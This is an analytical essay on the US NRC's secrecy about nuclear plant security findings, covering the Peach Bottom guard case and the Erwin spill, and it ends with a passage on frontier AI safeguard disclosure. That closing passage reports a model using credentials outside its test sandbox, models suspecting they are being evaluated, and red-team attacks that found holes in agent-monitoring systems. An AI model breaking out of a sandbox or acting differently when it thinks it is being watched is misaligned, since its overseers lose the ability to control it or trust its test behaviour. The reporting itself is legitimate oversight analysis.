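Protests began within a day of the NRC's announcement on 4 August 2004. Critics complained that nobody outside government could now tell whether the NRC and its licensees were doing their jobs. The critics did not, however, want plants to publish their defences. The NRC's staff came to share several of the critics' complaints. In early 2009, a proposal to publish much more failed because the commissioners' vote was tied.

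### Edward Markey's questions

Democracy Now!'s *Nuclear Power Plant Safety Lapses No Longer Public* (2004) reports that Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts warned the decision would "further deepen public skepticism of the commission's performance". The title is misleading, since the NRC kept publishing safety lapses and withheld only security ones.

On 23 August Markey sent the NRC seven questions. Five were about mock attacks, and most of these concerned a conflict of interest. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, had chosen Wackenhut, which guarded 30 of the 64 plants, to supply the mock attackers. The other two were about secrecy. He asked why the NRC could not publish even information that revealed no particular plant's weaknesses, and he requested all the agency's records on the decision, including its correspondence with the industry.

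In his answers of 1 October, Diaz (2004) wrote that the commissioners had spent many months weighing openness against the risk that "those who wish us harm" might misuse information. He also restated the decision, mentioned the planned public report, and said the internal records would follow later. He did not explain why disclosing a finding's colour would be dangerous, or separately address information that revealed no weakness.

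The NRC's general reply to letters from the public, also from October 2004, has almost the same passage, but it begins with the argument that terrorists could use even colours to choose a target. Diaz left that argument out of his answers to Markey, so people who had written to complain got a more specific reason than a member of Congress who had asked for one directly.

Diaz was more forthcoming about Wackenhut. He acknowledged that people might see a conflict of interest, but said that NRC staff would design and judge the exercises, and that NEI had promised not to use attackers at the plants where they normally worked. These precautions may have been enough, but because the results were secret, the public could not check whether the attackers tried as hard at plants Wackenhut guarded as at the others.

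### The hearing of September 2004

Public Citizen wrote to the NRC on 18 August to ask, among other things, who could review its decisions about secrecy. Tracy replied in November that the agency kept its oversight committees in Congress informed, and that the courts could review its refusals of freedom-of-information requests. But a hearing held by a House subcommittee on national security on 14 September suggests that the congressional check was fairly weak.

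Representative Dennis Kucinich of Ohio raised the main objection in his opening statement at a House Committee on Government Reform hearing, according to the transcript, *Homeland Security* (2005). The NRC had taken the security pages down after the 2001 attacks, reviewed them and put them back. "What has changed to make this information unacceptable for public review?" he asked. He also added Public Citizen's letter and one from UCS to the record.

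But Kucinich did not put this to the NRC's witnesses in his first round of questions. He asked Roy Zimmerman, who had announced the new policy in August, about two recent intrusions at plants and then about Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Kucinich doubted that the NRC would tell the public about a case like that today. Davis-Besse was a safety problem, though, so the 2004 decision would not have hidden it.

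Carolyn Maloney of New York asked why the NRC did not follow the GAO's recommendation to verify every repair. Reyes replied that specialists checked the repairs for all significant violations but only a sample of the minor ones. He added that the NRC's resident inspectors at each plant knew what the licensee had done. Zimmerman's example of a minor violation was a guard who forgets to log part of a patrol.

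That is a reasonable use of inspectors' time. But nearly all security findings get the lowest grade, so the evidence that most of them were fixed comes largely from the licensee. This strengthens the case for outside scrutiny. It also weakens UCS's argument that publication is harmless once a licensee has corrected or compensated for a weakness, because some of those corrections may not have worked.

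Diaz wrote to the subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, on 14 October to address members' concerns, and sent Kucinich a copy. The letter covered Wackenhut, minor violations and the growth in inspections, but not the withheld findings. The NRC's figures for that growth are hard to reconcile. Zimmerman had testified that the hours inspectors spent on site, not counting mock attacks, had risen fivefold since 2000. Diaz put the increase at more than 50 per cent by 2003. Both could be right if the hours jumped in 2004 or if the two men counted different things, but outsiders had no inspection reports to check.

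Congress did act on one point in 2005, when it made the annual report on mock attacks a legal requirement. The NRC then had to report the national totals, but it could still withhold the results for each plant.

By March 2005, according to Public Citizen (2005), Markey had complained to the NRC's inspector general that a National Academy of Sciences study on spent fuel pools was being suppressed, and suggested that the agency simply disliked its conclusions. In April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident, the Office of Rep. Edward J. Markey (2011) said that the NRC had told inspectors to keep some of the most serious weaknesses out of any document that would become public. Markey feared that the agency would use the secrecy to avoid taking action. These were safety inspections, and Markey was relying on what people had told him, so the episode is poor evidence about security findings.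 But it shows how secrecy in one area can make people suspicious about another.

### Pressure on the companies

In its 2008 comments, UCS argued that the NRC had made its own rules harder to enforce by withholding security grades. Wall Street had lowered its projections for companies whose published grades got worse, which gave managers a reason to avoid bad grades and to recover from them quickly. Withholding the security grades, UCS argued, shielded poor performers from scrutiny by investors and the public.

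UCS did not name a company or give a figure. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), which investigates misconduct in the federal government, gave slightly more evidence in its comments. POGO (2008) wrote that after film of sleeping guards at the Peach Bottom plant became public, one licensee told its staff to watch for inattention and long overtime "because we don't want a Peach Bottom here". POGO also described a mock attack on Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, in which the attackers overwhelmed the guards and reached plutonium and highly enriched uranium. After a news magazine reported the failure, the Energy Department ordered improvements across its weapons sites.

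POGO had a stake in these stories and did not name the licensee. The stories also concern vivid accounts of what went wrong. A White cell in a table is much less embarrassing than a film of sleeping guards, so POGO's examples support publishing descriptions more than colours. UCS's point about investors is the better argument for publishing colours, because an analyst can use a grade without knowing the details of the finding.

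NRC staff agreed with the general idea. In his 2006 paper, Reyes listed an extra incentive for licensees as an advantage of option 2B, a letter that would say whether inspectors had found anything, but not of option 2A, a letter that would never disclose this. The staff apparently thought that publishing results would put pressure on licensees, and that merely announcing an inspection would add little.

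It is harder to say how much pressure the secrecy removed. ScottMadden's account of the Salem case suggests that licensees dread the follow-up inspection that a serious finding brings, even apart from any publicity. Publicity may matter more for Green findings, because they bring no extra inspections and the NRC checks only some of the repairs. But a company has little to fear from publicity that gives only the rating "Green", however serious the lapse.

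### A say in the rules

Before the September 2001 attacks, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) and Ed Lyman, then at the Nuclear Control Institute, went to public NRC meetings on security almost every month. According to UCS, these meetings led to two staff papers of June 2001. After the 2004 decision, the public could still discuss the safety side of the Reactor Oversight Process with the NRC, but not its security indicators or security inspection procedures.

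Tracy had promised Public Citizen that the staff would continue holding periodic public meetings on security. But when Reyes described the staff's contacts with outsiders between March 2004 and February 2006, he mentioned only two such meetings. He also admitted that restricting access "has made it difficult for the staff to achieve the NRC's goal of openness".

Watchdog groups objected that withholding security information would deprive the NRC of outside help in improving its requirements. Public Citizen wrote that in the early 1990s citizens' groups had used information about plants' security to press the NRC into requiring protection against truck bombs. UCS considered *Voices from Inside the Fences*, a September 2002 report on plant security, a major factor in the NRC's orders on guards' training and fitness for duty. It also thought that a petition it filed jointly with the campaign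 group Mothers for Peace in April 2003 had shaped a rule on how safety and security measures affect each other.

Both date from before the NRC stopped publishing its findings, although UCS presented them as public achievements despite the blackout. They are better evidence that outsiders can contribute when they have some information. The NRC might have made the same changes anyway, and UCS was judging its own influence.

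The staff conceded the main point in a paper of 24 November 2008, which responded to that year's consultation. Borchardt (2008), by then the agency's executive director, wrote in *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* that withholding the security part of the NRC's assessments had "precluded effective public involvement in the security oversight process".

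UCS accepted that licensees needed closed sessions to discuss real events at their plants, but it suggested that the NRC follow Congress, which held public hearings on plant security and closed parts of them when necessary. The NRC has since moved partly in this direction by holding public meetings about the new grading procedure. Outsiders can again comment on the rules, but they still cannot see how inspectors apply them to a particular plant.

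### What the neighbours could learn

POGO objected that the NRC's annual report named no plants, so someone in Westchester County, New York, who was worried about the nearby Indian Point plant could learn nothing about it from the report. POGO also called the cover letters of inspection reports meaningless, because they did not explain how inspectors worked or what standards they used.

This criticism is fair about the annual report but somewhat unfair about the cover letters. The letters included the plant's name and, by late 2008, according to Borchardt, whether any findings were Green or greater-than-Green. A resident who read through them could already learn roughly what the Action Matrix has shown since 2012, but not which part of the plant's security was weak.

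Inspectors made 122 security findings in 2007, five of them above the lowest grade, according to Environmental Protection's *Nuclear Regulators Make Annual Security Report Available to Public* (2008). POGO also misread the report for that year as showing only five findings in total, which it found hard to believe. Its doubts came from a staff member who had watched more than 50 mock attacks at nuclear weapons sites and seen many failures. But POGO itself complained that power plants faced far fewer mock attackers than one major weapons plant did, and that their guards knew to within two or three hours when the attack would come, so one would expect those guards to win more often.

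After a plant lost a mock attack, POGO wanted the NRC to publish the result, whether the attackers had reached the target set, what damage they could have done, why the guards had failed and how the licensee had fixed the problem. It also wanted a description of any problems that other plants might share. That request is the hardest to defend, because an attacker could use the description to decide what to try elsewhere. Publishing only the result and the fact that the problem had been fixed would reveal much less.

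The NRC heard similar complaints at four public meetings in 2008. People said they learned about security at their local plant from "the news media or rumor mill", and they were particularly interested in the mock attacks. The industry and NEI replied that the NRC was already very open and had struck a reasonable balance.

Borchardt's staff mostly sided with the public. They recommended that the annual report name the sites with findings and give each finding's area and colour, and that the cover letters do the same. They had invited comments from other federal agencies, including the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and concluded that the information would not help anyone plan an attack. This conclusion contradicted what the NRC had written about colours in October 2004.

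The staff also relaxed their 2006 position on serious weaknesses that were covered only by temporary measures. They were now willing to publish once the licensee had "adequately compensated or corrected" the problem, which is close to UCS's position.

The four commissioners then in office split two to two on changing the policy of secrecy, and the NRC's rules count a tie as a rejection, according to POGO's *NRC Stalemates on Security Improvements*. The policy therefore stayed in place, although the agency's own staff wanted to change it. The NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2008* dates the vote to 21 January 2009. POGO did not report who voted which way, or why.

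Some of the proposals came back later, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Staff's view in November 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Name the plants with findings in the annual report | For | The public report still gives national totals |
| Publish the area and colour of each finding | For | The NRC still withholds both |
| Publish the procedure for grading findings | For | The NRC stopped treating it as sensitive in 2018 |
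| Put security back into the main Action Matrix | For, as a longer-term goal | The NRC did so in 2012 |

The NRC has conceded more on disclosing its general rules than on disclosing facts about individual plants. UCS had argued that publishing the grading procedure would reassure people by showing them that plants have several layers of defence and that most Green findings are not serious.

### Was the NRC afraid of bad publicity?

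The letters of October and November 2004 show that the commissioners had given their reasons in public, contrary to UCS's claim. But UCS was right that nobody had explained which "new factors or reconsidered old factors" led to the change. Tracy's remark about hindsight suggests that the NRC had reconsidered old ones.

UCS's explanation was that the commissioners feared bad press from the renewed mock attacks, which it inferred from earlier results and the timing. Diaz's answers to Markey make the timing look more suspicious than UCS realised. During the trial exercises of 2003 and 2004, the NRC had used its discretion not to enforce its rules in the usual way when a failure arose from the exercise itself or from the tougher design basis threat. That leniency was to end in November 2004, after which failures against the tougher threat would have begun to appear in the public tables if the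 NRC had still been publishing colours.

An innocent explanation fits the timing equally well. The results of tougher exercises reveal more about how to beat a plant's guards, so a cautious agency would have had more reason to withhold them.

Later events count somewhat against UCS. By 2008, as UCS itself pointed out, the first full cycle of exercises was over and the NRC no longer had reason to fear embarrassment. The attackers had not destroyed a complete target set in any exercise up to the end of 2006. If the NRC had mainly been hiding bad results, it could now have published good ones. Instead it continued the secrecy, which suggests that at least some commissioners believed the information was dangerous or were reluctant to reopen a settled policy.

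POGO interviewed every commissioner in about 2008 and reported that some did not believe terrorists seriously threatened the plants. If that is right, those commissioners had little reason to withhold findings for fear of terrorists. But POGO did not name them, and their views in 2008 are weak evidence of why the Commission voted as it did in March 2004. Without the records Markey asked for, fear of bad publicity remains a plausible guess.

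### A panel with security clearances

One UCS proposal would have let outsiders check the NRC without publishing anything sensitive. UCS wanted the agency to set up a temporary panel under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on outside bodies that advise the government. The panel would have at least five members, including someone from a campaign group, a state official, a reporter, a congressional staffer and a nuclear industry representative. All would need clearance to read Safeguards Information and other sensitive records.

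The panel would compare the secret version of the annual report with the public one, and could read the reports on individual mock attacks. It would judge whether the NRC had good reasons for what it withheld, and whether the public version gave a fair picture. The NRC would publish the panel's letter with the annual report. UCS modeled the panel on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which already wrote letters to the commissioners about its own reviews.

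UCS raised a good question for such a panel, though it did not make the connection. In December 2007 the NRC publicly asked licensees five questions about whether their guards were staying attentive. Exelon published its answers in full, Callaway and South Texas published part of theirs, Vermont Yankee and Indian Point published only the covering letter, and the Tennessee Valley Authority published nothing. UCS concluded that either Exelon had released sensitive information or the Tennessee Valley Authority had withheld harmless information. That conclusion is a little too quick, since one company may have given more detail about its guards than another. A reader with clearance could have settled the matter quickly by comparing the full answers.

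The public would still have had to take the panel's conclusion on trust, but the panel's members would have had opposing interests. A letter signed by both the industry's representative and the campaigner would have been much more convincing than the NRC's own assurance. If the two had disagreed, the public would have learned that too. The proposal would also have avoided nearly all of the NRC's objections to publication, because attackers would have learned nothing about any plant.

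The proposed panel had some weaknesses. The NRC would have set it up and might have helped choose its members. Campaigners or reporters who read the secret reports would have had to be careful from then on about what they said in public, which might have silenced some of the NRC's best-informed critics. UCS also thought that about three years would be enough to show whether the NRC was meeting its aims, but a panel that closed in 2012 could not have explained why findings fell by almost half in 2025.

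The staff do not seem to have taken up the idea. Borchardt did not mention the panel in his summary of the public comments or among the options he put to the commissioners, and it is unclear whether they ever considered it. He wrote that groups such as UCS and POGO wanted the NRC to release all security information that it had not marked as classified, Safeguards Information or security-related. Meeting that demand would have changed very little, because the NRC decided what to mark and treated the details of its findings as security-related. UCS had asked for someone independent to check those decisions.

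## Two cases in which withheld problems came out

Without a panel of that kind, outsiders can compare what the NRC knew with what it published only when a withheld problem comes out some other way. Two such problems came out in 2007, one involving sleeping guards at the Peach Bottom power plant in Pennsylvania and the other a uranium spill at a fuel factory in Tennessee. Official secrecy played a larger part in the Tennessee case than at Peach Bottom, where it mattered less than one might expect.

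### The warning about Peach Bottom

In late March 2007, the NRC's inspectors at Peach Bottom received a letter from a former security manager at Wackenhut, which guarded the plant for its owner, Exelon. The NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, later reconstructed what happened to the letter. The manager wrote that guards worn out by overtime and 12-hour shifts were napping for 10 to 15 minutes or longer, waking for radio checks or when colleagues woke them, then going back to sleep. He said guards were afraid to report this. He suggested putting cameras in the guard towers and "personnel staging areas", and asked the NRC not to contact him or tell either company about the letter.

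Region I, the NRC office responsible for the plant, saw no immediate safety issue and on 30 April asked Exelon to look into the allegations. Under NRC guidance, staff were supposed to refer as many allegations as possible to licensees, but not allegations against a licensee's own management. Two of the three concerns that Region I passed on were allegations against Exelon's management, namely that managers knew guards were sleeping and that guards feared retaliation from managers.

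Region I also did not tell Exelon the most useful details, which were that guards were waking one another for radio checks and that the manager had suggested watching the staging area. Staff may have been trying to protect the manager, but the inspector general gives no reason. Exelon's two investigators concentrated on the towers and never visited the staging area, also called the "ready room". They interviewed nine guards, none from the team that later appeared on video. On 30 May, Exelon reported that it had not substantiated the concerns.

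An NRC inspector noticed a weakness in Exelon's reply. Supervisors could hardly surprise a guard in a tower, so random radio checks were the only practical way to catch one asleep. The inspector phoned the plant to ask how the checks worked and was satisfied with the answer, and Region I closed the case on 22 August. But the manager had described guards waking one another to answer radio checks, and the checks could not catch guards who did that.

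The staff had some reason to doubt the letter. It gave no names or dates, and the NRC had not substantiated three complaints about the plant's guards in 2005. The letter's author told the inspector general that he could have supplied names if anyone had called.

### The video and the penalty

On 10 September a reporter from WCBS, a New York television station, told Region I that he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom, but refused to give details. Region I's staff met twice that day and judged the report a potentially significant safety issue, although they had treated a much more detailed letter as less urgent in March. The inspector general called this inconsistent. The prospect of a broadcast probably made much of the difference, because although a video is better evidence than a letter, nobody at the NRC had seen it yet.

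Region I obtained the video on 20 September and set up a special inspection the same day. The inspectors found that a guard had filmed four times between March and August, and that the video showed ten inattentive guards from one team, on both day and night shifts. The ready room was locked and a filing cabinet blocked the view into it, so supervisors could not check it unannounced. Even after Region I had the video, guards the inspectors interviewed denied knowing about any inattentive colleagues. A visit to the ready room in the spring might therefore have achieved far more than additional interviews.

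Exelon dismissed Wackenhut within days, the Associated Press reported. It rehired some of the Wackenhut guards but not the whistleblower, Kerry Beal, according to a press timeline in Three Mile Island Alert's *'Sleeping Guards' in the local news*. Whatever Exelon's reasons, this can't have reassured guards who already feared retaliation.

In December the NRC issued a follow-up report with one finding, on inattentive guards and an ineffective programme for spotting worrying behaviour among staff. It preliminarily graded the finding greater-than-Green. The agency later fined Exelon $65,000, the minimum for a Severity Level III violation, according to an ABC News story reproduced by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2010). Exelon agreed to pay but said "at no time was security compromised", because other guards were at checkpoints, in towers and on patrol.

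Exelon had a point, since guards in the ready room were allowed to read, eat or relax. But they also had to be ready to respond to an attack, and a guard asleep behind a locked door isn't ready to respond.

### Would publication have exposed the guards?

Before the reporter called, the guards, the former manager, Region I and Exelon all knew at least of the allegation. The public did not, mainly because there was no security finding to publish or to withhold under the 2004 order. NRC inspectors carried out a security inspection at Peach Bottom from 30 April to 4 May, the same week that Region I wrote to Exelon, but did not check whether guards were attentive. A full table of security colours would therefore have shown nothing about the sleeping guards, and neither would the inspection's cover letter.

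Secrecy may have hidden the fact that nobody had checked the former manager's claim about Peach Bottom. The public report on Vermont Yankee in 2002 described which searches and tests the inspector had watched. If a similar report on Peach Bottom had been published, he could have seen that inspectors had visited the plant without testing his claim, and could have complained months earlier.

Region I lost about five and a half months between the letter and the reporter's call, mostly because it relied on Exelon to investigate itself. In a commentary on the inspector general's report, POGO called this practice an inherent conflict of interest. It would have been reasonable to keep the allegation quiet in April, since knowing that a plant's guards were asleep would help an attacker. But officials who keep a weakness secret until it is fixed have to make sure the repair gets done.

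Once the case was public, the NRC became much more open. It announced the special inspection in a press release, and in November the NRC (2007) sent Senator Arlen Specter a copy of the inspectors' report. In January the NRC (2008) publicly acknowledged inattentive guards at "a handful" of plants. A month later it published a review of its own conduct, *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008).

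For the December follow-up report, the NRC put the sensitive material in a separate attachment so that it could release the rest. Reyes had rejected a similar approach, releasing edited reports, in 2006. Editing one famous report is much easier than editing every routine one, but readers learned what the finding was about, which they would not have learned from an ordinary cover letter.

### Five public questions, and some secret answers

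The NRC suspected that the problem was wider. In Dorman (2007), *security attentiveness*, an internal email, an NRC manager reminded colleagues that an inspector at Indian Point had recently found an inattentive guard at an entrance on a Sunday afternoon. On 12 December the NRC (2007) issued Bulletin 2007-01, in which it cited incidents at several sites and "a negative trend" across the country. It gave licensees 60 days to answer five questions, which in plainer language were:

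1. How do you prevent, detect and correct inattentiveness among guards, especially when they cover for one another?
2. How do you make sure that staff report security concerns, and know they will not suffer for it?
3. How do you make sure that managers oversee the programme for observing staff behaviour?
4. What have your own assessments of these matters found in the past two years?
5. How do you check that you are supervising contractors effectively?

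Anyone could read the questions, but access to the answers depended on the plant. The answers UCS found ranged from complete sets, provided by Exelon and by Fermi 2 in Michigan, to none from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA).

The differences in how much the plants published are largely explained by the bulletin's instructions. The NRC told licensees to mark anything proprietary, sensitive or otherwise protected before sending it in, but did not say which kinds of answer it considered sensitive, so in practice each company first decided what to protect in its own answers. The two plants that published only their covering letters, Vermont Yankee and Indian Point, both belonged to Entergy, which suggests a company policy more than a judgement about either plant.

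Some of the answers deserved protection. The NRC suggested that licensees answer the first question by describing their communication checks and how they rotated guards between posts, and an attacker could use a precise schedule. It is much harder to see how knowing the way a company handles fear of retaliation or supervises its contractors would help an attacker. TVA withheld even its covering letter, so it almost certainly withheld some harmless material. After Peach Bottom, Exelon had more reason than most companies to show what it had changed.

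Readers could therefore learn very little from the blank responses. A company might have left its response blank because it had a serious problem, because its answer was detailed, or because its lawyer was cautious. UCS asked the NRC to give clear guidance in future about what it expected to be public, and to require that at least the covering letters be public.

The answers were also less complete than the NRC wanted. UCS's David Lochbaum wrote to the agency about this in 2008, in a letter the NRC indexed as *Incomplete Responses to First Round of Submittals to BL 2007-01*. The NRC's template for *Closeout of Security Bulletin 2007-01*, the letter that ended each plant's case, has a standard passage about the staff's request for more information, so such requests must have been common. Outsiders could check Exelon's answers for gaps, but they had to rely on the NRC to check TVA's.

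### The spill at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, makes fuel for the US Navy and dilutes weapons-grade uranium for use in power plants. The Reactor Oversight Process does not cover it because it is a fuel factory. On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked there, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* (2007).

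Workers had drained some filters to move the glovebox (a sealed work cabinet) that held them, and had not closed the system tightly again. When solution next flowed through the line, it leaked into the glovebox and out through drains onto the floor. Workers had reported a yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before, but supervisors assumed it was harmless natural uranium from earlier tests.

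The danger was criticality, an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction, which can start when enough enriched uranium collects in the wrong shape. This could have happened in either the glovebox or a lift pit. The NRC judged that a chain reaction would probably have exposed at least one worker to enough radiation to cause acute illness or death.

This was a safety accident, not an attack or a failure by guards, and it became secret because of where it happened. On 10 May 2004 the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors had warned the NRC, in a classified letter, about the amount of public information on Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies, a Virginia company that also handled highly enriched uranium. That August the NRC adopted a policy of marking nearly everything about their naval work "Official Use Only", and it removed 1,740 documents from its public archive. The policy had the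 same marking, so the public could not read it.

The policy rested on the idea that individually harmless pieces of information can become useful to an attacker when combined. Pierson (2005), in *Update of Communication Plan for Withholding Information from the Public*, set out how staff should apply it. Inspection reports were secret by default, and staff did not need to review most documents individually. The argument is plausible for a large collection of plans and inventories. But almost any document could be part of such a combination, and under a blanket rule nobody had to ask what a particular document would add.

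An exception might have covered the spill. Pierson exempted the uranium-dilution project and activities outside the plant's high-security area, and staff were to review both case by case. The spill happened in the dilution facility, but inside the high-security area. In a letter to Congress that Secrecy News posted online, NRC chairman Dale Klein later said the records described how workers handled highly enriched uranium there.

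### How the spill became public

The accident came to light because a law on "abnormal occurrences" requires the NRC to tell Congress each year about significant safety events, including the date and place. The NRC's staff described the spill in the *Draft Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* but wrote "location withheld for security reasons".

The commissioners took a special vote to name the plant, according to *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, an Associated Press story published by CBS News. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko had already named it in a memo, arguing that an informed reader could identify it from other public documents, according to *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant*, a New York Times story reproduced by Three Mile Island Alert. He was right, because only two companies had licences for this kind of work and the draft gave the date the NRC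 had licensed the dilution facility.

The final report reached Congress in April 2007, more than 13 months after the spill. On 3 July John Dingell and Bart Stupak, the Democrats who led the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and its investigations subcommittee, wrote to Klein to criticise the policy. The committee's senior Republicans, Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield, sent the NRC a similar letter the same day. All four accepted that the agency should withhold sensitive security information, but objected that it had withheld much more than that. Senator James Inhofe, a supporter of nuclear power, told the NRC that it was unreasonable to keep the event's "mere occurrence" secret.

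The House members' most serious complaint was that secrecy had kept people from using their legal right to request a hearing. In February 2007 the NRC changed the plant's licence by an order that required safety improvements. Anyone affected by such a change may ask for a hearing, but the order was marked Official Use Only, so nobody outside knew there was anything to contest. The NRC (2007) released the order on 19 July, and six requests for a hearing followed. On 22 August Klein admitted that the NRC "did not explicitly address" hearing rights when it adopted the policy.

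On 31 August the commissioners overturned the 2004 policy. The NRC (2007) announced that staff would now review documents about the two companies, black out the sensitive parts and release the rest. About 1,900 documents written since the start of 2004 were still secret. Staff were to review them by May 2008 and release those that showed how the agency had overseen the plants, including inspection reports and enforcement actions. An NRC spokesman conceded that the old policy "went too far", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Nuclear agency to release thousands of secret documents* (2007).

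### What secrecy changed at Erwin

Secrecy does not seem to have delayed the repairs. The company stopped processing highly enriched uranium in the area, removed the glovebox and filled the lift pit with concrete. The NRC held three readiness reviews before it allowed work to restart. All of this, and the February order, came before the public knew, though some local officials did. Tennessee's radiation-protection agency received the inspection report in June 2006, and an NRC inspector spoke to the mayor of Erwin within weeks of the spill.

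Secrecy kept outsiders from judging whether the NRC had done enough. The agency gave the violation its second most serious rating but imposed no fine, preferring an agreement to improve the company's safety culture. That may have been the better choice, but Stupak could question it only after the facts came out, as he did in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007). The February order also revealed that the spill was one of nine violations or test failures at the plant since 2005.

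The NRC did what Kucinich had feared in 2004 when it kept the spill at Erwin, a serious safety problem, from the public. No summary of security findings would have revealed the spill, because it was not a security failure.

### Cases that never come out

These two cases are a biased sample. The problem at Peach Bottom came out because a guard secretly filmed his colleagues and a television station was interested, and the accident at Erwin came out because it was serious enough that the law required a report to Congress. Problems that nobody filmed and no law required anyone to report may still be secret, so these two cases can't show how common such problems are.

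The benefits of secrecy are even harder to see. A group that gave up on attacking a plant because it could not learn enough would not appear in the NRC's records. The lack of any attack after the disclosures also does not prove that disclosure was safe, because there had been practically no armed attacks on US plants before then.

The NRC's review of its secret fuel-factory documents partly avoids the first problem, because staff looked at a whole class of records and not just the ones that had leaked. By early September 2007 they had identified 60 licensing actions and six orders, at these and other fuel facilities, that they could release with redactions. That is better evidence of excessive secrecy than a single spill. Security findings at power plants probably include a smaller share of harmless material, since they are about security by definition, but the NRC does not appear to have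 published a similar review of them.

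## What is published and held back about the safeguards of frontier AI models

The companies that make frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, grade the models' safeguards themselves. No regulator grades them the way the NRC grades plant security. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document with test results and conclusions about the model's dangers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes periodic risk reports with some passages removed.

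Most published verdicts are about overall risk, which depends on what a model could help someone do, whether it might act against its developer's wishes (misalignment), and how well the safeguards hold. A "low" rating could mean that the safeguards are strong or that the model could do little harm without them. The difference would matter a great deal if someone stole the model, because a thief could remove many of the safeguards.

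### Anthropic's ratings

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company can offer Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5.2's misalignment as low. In one set of tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show how high the rate could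 go before the risk would no longer count as low.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the biology results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that Anthropic had teams use the model on research exercises, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic had disclosed the figures, but readers still could not check the conclusion.

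The rating words are also easy to misread. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos 5, whose summary had rated the alignment risk "low" while a later section rated it "very low". Someone who read only the summary would have had the wrong rating. Anthropic also wrote on the launch page that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was "low", but this described how the model acted in tests, not the risk of a catastrophe.

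Two months later, the official risk rating became "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said the rating reflected its "increased uncertainty" after those incidents. The company had therefore become less sure of its earlier estimate but had not necessarily measured a more dangerous model, a difference that readers can't see from a one-word rating.

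### Claims about the safeguards themselves

Anthropic has made at least one public claim strictly about safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties on the company's biological-weapons filters that ran from April to September.

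The criterion is unusually clear, and Anthropic published it before it had the result. But it compares one group of testers with another, so passing does not show how long the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. A company can have excellent testers and weak filters. Better testers will find more flaws, though, so passing does mean that Anthropic is better placed to improve its safeguards.

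A safeguard also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that led Anthropic to downgrade a verdict it had given in February. No reader could have found this gap in the February report, and a reviewer with the unredacted text probably could not have either, unless someone at Anthropic already knew of it. Finding it would have required checking the systems themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help keep the company to its mission, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but according to The Next Web, it had not asked for one.

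METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has run some checks of that kind. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, and METR published a report in March 2026. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, describes the results as "several novel vulnerabilities" at Anthropic and "a number of" them at OpenAI. These results are better evidence about the monitoring than a company's own statement that it works. They provide little evidence about the filters that stop users from getting help with weapons, because the exercises tested monitors for misbehaving agents.

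### OpenAI's GPT-5 and a British government test

METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 shows clearly what a company had removed. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by acting on its own. It estimated that GPT-5 could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes.

When someone asked whether the public version was complete, METR's Lucas Sato answered that it was not and listed the cuts. According to Sato, they were:

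- details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI.

Sato wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight. The list is short and helpful. The checklist is the most awkward item on it, because it contained OpenAI's assurances about matters METR could not observe directly, and the exact wording of an assurance determines how much the company has promised.

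The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before their release. In December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reported that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This finding is a reason to be careful with other people's grades rather than a grade itself, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Anthropic had also acknowledged the problem and said that it made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

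### Outsiders who read the full text

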